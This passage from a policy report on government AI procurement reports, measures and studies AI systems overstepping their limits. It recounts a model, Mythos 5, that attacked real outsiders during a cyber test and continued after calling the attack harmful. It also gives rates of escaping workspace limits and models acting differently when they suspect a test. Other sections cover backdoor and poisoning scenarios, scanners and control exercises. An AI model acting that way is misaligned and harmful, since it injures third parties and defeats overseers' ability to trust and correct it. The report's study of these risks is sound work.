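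Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. They started from a summary of the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real, and then let the model continue its task. In separate trials, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

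With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

Asking a model what it would do is an easy test that can mislead. Mythos 5 gave the right answer and then did the opposite. Most of the other models also showed some degree of mismatch between what they said and what they did, although its size depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

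To find out whether the incident was a fluke, UK AISI built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an outsider to complete its task. Anthropic had run a similar experiment.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) | Took at least one severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested |
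| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested |

In both experiments, Mythos 5 behaved much worse than the Claude models that followed it. The misbehavior rates for those newer models differ widely between the experiments, by a factor of about 100 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, such as faking an identity, and used different scenarios. An agency could use either column to compare models, but should not treat either as the chance that a model will misbehave in its own office.

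Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the newer Claude models' improvement came from evaluation awareness. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero in the table, but their stated reasons for holding back differed. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or against the rules, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if the opportunity were easier.

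### From a case to a rate

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs (21%) at UK AISI, while Anthropic's July search found six bad runs in 141,006 (about 0.004%). Both counts are accurate, though the first rate is about 5,000 times the second. UK AISI counted attempts at one very hard exercise, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that there was no permitted solution. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude might have had internet access, and most of those probably never gave the model the same incentive to misbehave.

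Neither figure applies to an agency that uses a model to summarize reports, because nobody would be asking the model to break into anything and the filters would normally be on. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, but it also gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they could not complete without getting past the limits of their workspace. Mythos 5 tried to get past them in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. A government office can easily create this situation by accident, for example by forgetting to give an agent access to a file it needs.

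Some government users also work under conditions closer to those of the test than the public does. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation, without the filters on the related public model. Parts of the National Security Agency had access to it in June 2026, before White House limits ended that access.

A buyer can calculate an incident rate only if it knows how much the model was used. If one vendor reports three incidents in 10 million agent tasks and another reports one in 10,000, the second vendor's rate is more than 300 times as high, even though it reported fewer incidents. Vendors rarely publish the number of tasks, and their incident counts leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

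A single case can still be enough to act on, because it shows that a failure is possible in a certain setting, and the agency can often change that setting. After these incidents, an agency has good reason to cut off internet access that an AI agent doesn't need, tell the agent what is off limits, and instruct it to stop if it can't finish the job within those limits.

### Grok's record and the government's purchases

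The failures of xAI's Grok happened in public. In July 2025, two months after the "white genocide" episode, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and said a change to the software around the model had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to produce large numbers of sexualized images of real women, and some of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and EU regulators opened investigations.

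US agencies kept buying Grok. Six days after the Hitler posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million and similar deals with its competitors. In September 2025, GSA made Grok available to federal agencies for 42 cents each for 18 months. On January 12, 2026, while the scandal over the images was still growing, Secretary Hegseth announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks. The next month, xAI reportedly agreed to Grok's use on classified systems for all lawful purposes, the condition that Anthropic had refused.

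Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned how xAI had won the Pentagon award. The consumer group Public Citizen and its allies asked OMB to bar Grok from federal use, arguing that it failed the administration's own requirements for truthful and neutral AI. Hegseth, by contrast, said in his January speech that he wanted AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

Wired reported that GSA dropped xAI from a planned round of agreements after the Hitler posts, and that the White House later told the agency to put it back. The posts seem to have delayed the deal by weeks but not prevented it.

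Three public failures in about eight months are evidence about how carefully xAI checks changes before releasing them, and xAI also makes the changes to the government product. The failures are arguably weaker evidence about the government product itself, because the chatbot on X has different instructions and filters. If xAI's explanation was right, the Hitler posts came from a layer that the government version might not share. An agency could have asked xAI what it had fixed and then tested the government version for the same faults.

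Incidents also do not seem to be the reason the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. The designation came before any of the break-ins were disclosed, and the dispute was about contract terms.

### The disclosure problem

Anthropic could probably have kept its incidents quiet, because the two affected companies it could reach in July had not detected the activity. Google's break-ins happened in May but became public only in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. If buyers count published incidents, a developer that searches its records and reports what it finds will look worse than one that never searches.

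In another invented example, eight of ten developers have had a model break into an outside system. Four of them search their records and publish the break-ins they find. Of the six developers with no published incident, four have also had a break-in, so a clean public record lowers the chance of a past break-in only from 80% to 67%. An agency that rejected every developer with a published incident would exclude the four that had looked for problems and choose from six others, most of which had a break-in that nobody had examined.

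A thorough search also takes a lot of work. After its first search missed the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A report of no known incidents is much stronger evidence when the developer has done a search like this, so an agency should ask how many records the vendor searched and how.

Anthropic drew some ridicule for publishing. TechSpot wrote that the company had issued a mea culpa in "classic corpo-speak". Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quoted analysts who asked whether the July disclosure was marketing. They had reason to ask, because a story about a model that can break into companies also advertises how capable the model is, and Anthropic had used the July post to contrast its incidents favorably with OpenAI's. The September account is harder to explain as marketing, because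 in it Anthropic withdrew its own more flattering diagnosis and admitted a mistake in training a product it was selling.

UK AISI, which had no model to sell, published a report on an embarrassing problem with its own security a week after finding it. Government testers can reduce the reliance on developers to disclose problems because they can report on a model whether or not its developer would have, but they see only the runs they conduct themselves.

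### Whether a vendor would have to report it

Procurement rules mostly define an incident as something that happens to data or a computer system, but in these cases the model carried out the intrusion. The victims were private companies and a volunteer programmer, and none of the published accounts mentions government data.

GSA's clause requires a contractor to report a material violation within 72 hours, but none of its main terms covers a model that attacks a third party or ignores the limits of its task. A vendor that saw its model do either in a test would therefore probably not have to report it, even if agencies were using the same model. A separate seven-day notice applies if the contractor finds that a change has materially weakened the model's guardrails. Anthropic's tests of the version it chose for Mythos 5 showed only a small decline within the normal range, so that duty probably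 wouldn't have applied either.

How a model's misconduct inside an agency is treated would depend on what the model accessed. If an agent sent personnel files to an outside server, that would be a data breach under almost any rule. If the agent got past the limits of its workspace, found nothing useful and stopped, the vendor would probably have no duty to report it under the GSA clause. The agency might have to report it, because the federal information-security law's definition of an incident includes violations of security policy, but someone at the agency would have to notice it first.

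The laws on AI safety don't fill the gap for buyers. California's SB 53 requires reports when a loss of control causes death or injury, or when a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Neither condition covers the conduct of Mythos 5, which deceived outsiders and injured nobody. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models. That might cover some of the break-ins, but the reports go to the AI Office, not to the ministries that use the models.

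The Senate bill that Banks and Gillibrand proposed in October comes closest, because it would require large defense AI vendors to disclose such conduct even if no data leaked. Civilian agencies would still have to ask for this information in their own contracts.

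## Which risks each kind of evidence covers

An agency that writes its own contract terms can't ask for everything, so it needs to know which evidence bears on the risk it fears. The table rates each kind of evidence by how much a good result should raise the agency's odds that the risk is absent. "Strong" means several-fold. "Weak" means a little, or only for some versions of the risk. "None" means the likelihood ratio is so close to 1 that the result shouldn't affect the decision.

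| Evidence | Data exposure | Foreign control | Jailbreaks and hijacking | Backdoors and hidden loyalties | Misalignment | Change or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of vendor and developer | Weak | Strong | None | Weak | None | Weak |
| Security certificates | Strong | Weak | Weak | None | None | Weak |
| System card and other vendor documents | Weak | None | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
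| Behavioral tests | Weak | None | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Weight scans and audits | None | None | None | Weak | Weak | None |
| Records of training data and origin | Weak | Weak | None | Weak | Weak | None |
| Outside review of the developer | Weak | None | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
| Record of incidents | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |

No kind of evidence is strong for the last three risks. An agency can protect itself against a model being changed or withdrawn by signing a contract or holding a copy of the weights, but a contract can't remove a backdoor or correct a misaligned model.

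The ratings apply only to good results. A bad one, such as a working trigger, can be worth much more.

### The disputed cells

Many security officials would treat a vendor's ownership as strong evidence about backdoors. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study of Chinese AI for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a good reason for this. Chinese rules on generative AI give the authorities access to a developer's training data and model parameters, and no Chinese company can refuse when the Communist Party asks for help. But this is only evidence that the authorities have an opportunity to plant a backdoor, and in the earlier example, buying only domestic models reduced the rate of backdoors from 3% to just 2%.

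A clean scan would deserve a "strong" rating if real backdoors resembled the fixed-sentence ones that Microsoft's scanner usually finds, but nobody knows how many do. Model size also limits some methods. Resilience Media (2026) describes a challenge in which outside teams had to tell clean models from sabotaged ones. Statistical analysis of the weights was fairly fast because it didn't need large numbers of test inputs, but it worked less well on larger and more complicated models, which are what agencies mostly buy.

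Certificates rate "None" for backdoors even though a certified host is less likely to let an intruder swap the weights for a doctored copy. A hash check covers that risk with less effort, and neither the certificate nor the hash is evidence about anything that happened before delivery.

Behavioral tests are weaker evidence about misalignment because models can behave differently when they recognize a test. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a paper on alignment in national security, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time on some misalignment tests, up from less than 10% for the model before it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more.

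Records of training data become much stronger evidence once somebody discovers a poisoned dataset.

### When the evidence agrees or clashes

Agreement between sources is reassuring only if they are independent. A system card, a questionnaire and a bill of materials may all repeat one claim by the developer's security team, in which case the three together provide little more evidence than one.

Evidence that seems to conflict often concerns different risks. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 of CAISI's public hijacking attacks, but its developer, Z.ai, is a Chinese company under US trade restrictions. An agency can believe both that outsiders would find the model hard to hijack and that the Chinese government could give orders to Z.ai.

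Grok is the opposite case, with a domestic owner and a poor public record. It is available on GenAI.mil, which more than 3 million military and civilian staff can use. Lawfare notes that the public can't see the results of whatever tests the government should have run on it.

Conflicting results about the same risk are harder to weigh. Anthropic's tests showed only a slight decline in alignment in the version of Mythos 5 it chose to sell, but Mythos 5 later attacked real companies. The agency should give more weight to the attacks, because they were real regardless of what the model believed.

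Demanding one kind of evidence can also make another less reliable. CNAS warns that if agencies penalize models whose written reasoning contains plans to deceive the user, developers will have a reason to train models to produce reasoning that looks clean, and the deception may remain. An agency should ask what the developer found in the reasoning and how it responded, but shouldn't make clean reasoning a condition of buying the model.

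### Two bids for two jobs

Suppose an agency receives two bids. One offers a closed model from a domestic developer, with FedRAMP and ISO 42001 certificates and a system card, but no outsider has reviewed the developer's work. The other offers an open-weight model from a developer in a rival state. A domestic integrator would run it in a government data center, cut off from outside networks except for the service itself. Government testers have run a full set of behavioral tests on the finished product and scanned the weights, and found nothing serious.

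The first job is a chatbot that answers the public's questions about passports and benefits. It has no access to private records and can't act in other software, so a backdoor could do little more than produce bad answers, which staff could find and correct. Factual errors, political slant and jailbreaks are more likely problems, and ordinary tests are good at finding all three. The foreign bid comes with such tests. The domestic bid has only a system card, which describes the model before anyone turned it into this chatbot. On this evidence, the agency should choose the foreign bid if the law allows it.

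That advantage might not last. The agency could easily put the same test questions to the domestic model through its normal interface. If the model passed, the two bids would be about equal on the risks that matter here, and the agency could choose between them on price and quality.

The agency should reject the foreign bid if the chatbot will also advise people traveling to Taiwan, or if the testers checked for slant only in English, since DeepSeek's models repeated party narratives more often in Chinese. Whichever bid it chose, the agency would have to reconsider if someone later connected the chatbot to case files, because a hijacked chatbot could then leak them.

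The second job is an agent that writes code on sensitive networks, where one hidden flaw could cost far more than the contract. In this invented example, poisoned data or a rogue insider has put a backdoor into 2% of models from either country, and the rival state has had backdoors put into another 3% of its own developers' models. A scan finds half of the first group but none of the second, because the state can test its backdoors against the published scanner before release.

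| Bid for the coding job | Remaining chance of a backdoor |
|---|---|
| Domestic model as offered, with no scan | 2% |
| Foreign model with a clean scan | 4% |
| Foreign model with a clean scan, if the state sabotages only 0.5% of models | 1.5% |
| Domestic model after a clean scan by an outside tester | 1% |

The unscanned domestic model is less risky than the scanned foreign one if the rival state sabotages at least about 1% of its developers' models, but a buyer outside that state has no way to learn the rate. Scanning the domestic model too removes the need to guess the rate, because the domestic model is then less risky whenever the rival state sabotages any models.

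On misalignment, however, the foreign bid has better evidence, because testers have watched its model work as an agent. Domestic origin does not protect against misalignment, as the record of Mythos 5 shows.

The agency should therefore accept neither bid for the coding job as it stands. It should offer the domestic bidder the work on two conditions. An outsider must be able to scan the weights on the developer's premises and examine who could alter the training run, and the agency must be able to test the agent in a copy of its own network first. The Department of War's use of Claude shows that a closed model can run on government systems without giving its developer access afterwards. If the bidder refuses these terms, the agency might do better to keep human programmers on its most sensitive code for now.

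Good code review would make the choice of bidder less important. If reviewers who didn't rely on the same model caught four in five planted flaws, the expected damage would fall by about four-fifths under either bid. The domestic model would still be safer, but the difference in expected damage would be smaller, and a large difference in price might then outweigh it.

### If inspection can't rule out a backdoor

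The coding job illustrates the best argument for current procurement rules. If inspection has a likelihood ratio close to 1, the agency's final odds that the model has a backdoor depend almost entirely on how much it already trusted the maker. A government that can't find backdoors should therefore care a great deal about who had the chance to plant one.

Fedasiuk (2026), who opposes broad bans, concedes in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor. Britain's experience of inspecting Huawei's equipment suggests the same conclusion.

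The reasoning is sound, but the agency's starting estimate has to cover everyone who could have planted a backdoor, not only the owner.

Banerjee and Aarne give a hypothetical example set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal the passwords of engineers at an American AI company and learn how it filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with material that the filters will let through. The company's next coding model adds subtle bugs, but only when it detects signs of an American setting, such as naming styles used only by federal contractors. The bugs are rare enough to pass for ordinary mistakes, and the company takes nine months to discover the sabotage. By then, banks, defense contractors and government agencies have built code written by the model into their systems.

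The scenario is fiction, but its steps are plausible. A single researcher got text into DeepSeek's training data, and Miyazono, in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, finds it easy to imagine a state poisoning a rival's AI. An ownership rule would have approved the sabotaged American model. A strict rule might encourage such attacks, because a state that wants to reach American agencies would have to sabotage a model they can still buy.

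Domestic developers also answer to a government. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, worry about models with a hidden loyalty to executive branch officials. That branch has plenty of leverage over developers because it awards contracts, licenses chip exports and can bring antitrust cases. Every agency now able to test for such a loyalty is also part of that branch. A company might also bias its model unprompted, in the hope of faster approval. They want Congress to set up its own technical team to test the models that government uses. They cite no known case of such a loyalty, so the danger is speculative, but trusting domestic developers more would not reduce it.

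Trust in the maker protects even less against misalignment, which can occur without an attacker and which American and Chinese developers both have to solve. A more capable model may make the problem worse because it pursues the wrong aim more effectively. CNAS suggests that military and intelligence work may expose faults that ordinary use doesn't, since war produces situations that training never covered. Developers also train models to be honest and harmless, while an intelligence agency may want one that keeps secrets and helps deceive an enemy.

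So if inspection is poor at finding backdoors, officials have reason to learn more about a model's maker than its nationality. Those who doubt that inspection can find a backdoor have the most reason to add the training questions missing from GSA's clause to their own contracts.

### What the reform proposals would require

The most practical proposal for an ordinary agency is *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* by TAIRC, a research group that studies AI evaluation. The agency itself writes the first file, which describes the task, the people it affects and the decisions that officials must make themselves. A second file identifies the exact system on offer, including its standing instructions, filters and subcontractors. The tests must resemble the agency's work. For a tool that summarizes documents, testers would count invented claims, missing provisions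 and outdated law separately, because a single accuracy score would hide the errors that matter most.

TAIRC would also reject some popular substitutes for evidence, such as benchmark scores reported without the test conditions and safeguards that rely on human reviewers who lack the time or authority to disagree with the model. The package would have exposed how little evidence supported the domestic chatbot bid. It requires much less evidence about how the developer trained the model, so a model with a well-hidden backdoor could pass.

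Remler is concerned only with foreign adversaries, mainly China. He would have the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, covering at least hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. Under new guidelines, American cloud companies would test such models for backdoors and other faults, and publish the results before offering the models to customers. The national laboratories would run classified tests. His other three recommendations concern security alerts, coordination with allies and regular reports on China's AI industry.

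Three days may be enough for tests that CAISI already knows how to run. The backdoor tests are less promising because a cloud company has no reliable method to use, and buyers might trust a published pass more than they should. Remler also argues that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. That principle is good, and it equally supports testing American models.

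Fedasiuk proposes security standards for models distributed through American infrastructure, whatever country they come from. The aim is to stop casual attackers and establish who is responsible when a sophisticated attack succeeds. NIST could offer a safety certificate for model weights, much like those for electrical appliances, and cloud companies could distribute only models that met minimum scores on jailbreak tests. Sites that host models would document where each model came from and scan it for known signs of poisoning. By April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had flagged about 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, though a suspicious file is not necessarily an attack.

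Fedasiuk opposes a general ban partly because dozens of sites offer the Chinese models and thousands of other models derive from them. This is a persuasive argument against banning public use, but a government has much more control over its own purchases. Smalley describes the House committees' narrower ban, which covers Chinese models in federal contract work. The government could enforce it wherever contractors know what their products contain. That ban would exclude the foreign bid from both jobs. Fedasiuk would bar contractors only from models that process data where a foreign adversary can reach it, so a copy of the foreign model in a government data center could compete for either job.

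CNAS made the main 2026 proposal for bringing alignment into procurement. Developers would make claims about their training that outsiders could verify without seeing trade secrets. For sensitive work, agencies would consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one model could check another, and would support outside evaluators. They would also hold exercises in which a team plays a hostile model. The team would get the access the model would have, such as email and code repositories, and try to do harm unnoticed.

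These exercises are probably the best idea in any of the proposals. They test the agency's own defenses against both backdoors and misalignment, and they don't require the vendor's help or a method for reading weights. Cryptographic proofs of training, by contrast, are still far too slow for large language models, and two developers that trained on the same poisoned web pages may share a flaw. The defense law for fiscal 2026 could offer a way to introduce the exercises, because it requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing AI before they buy it.

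Banerjee and Aarne propose instead that intelligence agencies test the security of the systems developers use for training, and that private security firms try to poison leading models. These tests would provide direct evidence of how easily outsiders can plant a backdoor, which buyers now have to guess.

| Proposal | Evidence it would require | Who would produce it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
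| TAIRC | Tests on the agency's own task and a record of the exact system | The agency and the vendor | How the developer trained the model |
| Remler | Hijacking, jailbreak, censorship and backdoor tests | The Commerce Department and cloud companies | American models |
| Fedasiuk | Records of origin, scans for known poisoning, minimum safety scores | Hosting sites, cloud companies and certifiers | New kinds of backdoor |
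| CNAS | Verifiable training claims, outside evaluations, exercises with a simulated hostile model | Developers, evaluators and the agency | Training proofs are not ready |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Results of attempts to break into developers and poison models | Intelligence agencies and security firms | Misalignment that nobody planted |

### Cost, skill and competition

Most purchasing offices couldn't do this work alone. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, points out that they generally lack the experts, test environments and classified information needed to judge a leading model's hacking abilities. She proposes that CAISI publish common standards, that accredited outside assessors do the testing, and that the National Security Agency supply threat details in a classified annex. Spreading the tests among several assessors would also make it harder for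 one office to suppress an unwelcome result, which matters given the doubts about CAISI's independence.

The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, reviewed AI purchases at four agencies and found that none was systematically collecting lessons for the next purchase. TAIRC cites the April 2026 review, which covered 13 purchases. A shared file of test results and contract terms would cost little and would help small agencies most.

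Central testing is affordable. Remler puts the cost of CAISI's work on Chinese models at $10 million to $20 million a year. Doubling the higher figure to include American models would bring it to $40 million a year, while the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI developers had a combined ceiling of $800 million.

The effect on competition is harder to predict. An agency might first give extra points to bidders whose models have passed a government evaluation. Tillipman warns that this advantage can become a minimum requirement without any new law, and that large contractors will pass the requirement on to their suppliers. Firms that can't afford the evaluation would drop out. That would undermine the plan to buy from two independent developers, so the government should pay for small firms' evaluations if it wants to keep a choice of suppliers.

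Delay also carries risks, and the Pentagon held in its January 2026 AI strategy that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be a fair judgment about a chatbot that an agency can replace next month. It is less convincing for a model central to a large ministry's work because, as Remler points out, staff build procedures and customized versions around it and find it expensive to leave. An agency buying such a model should insist on the evidence before it signs the contract.

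The coding job would be easier to award with a third bid, from a domestic developer whose weights the agency could scan itself. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States has no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance buyers want. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September on legislation to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. A good American open-weight model could still have been trained on poisoned data, but agencies and independent researchers could examine the same weights and compare findings.
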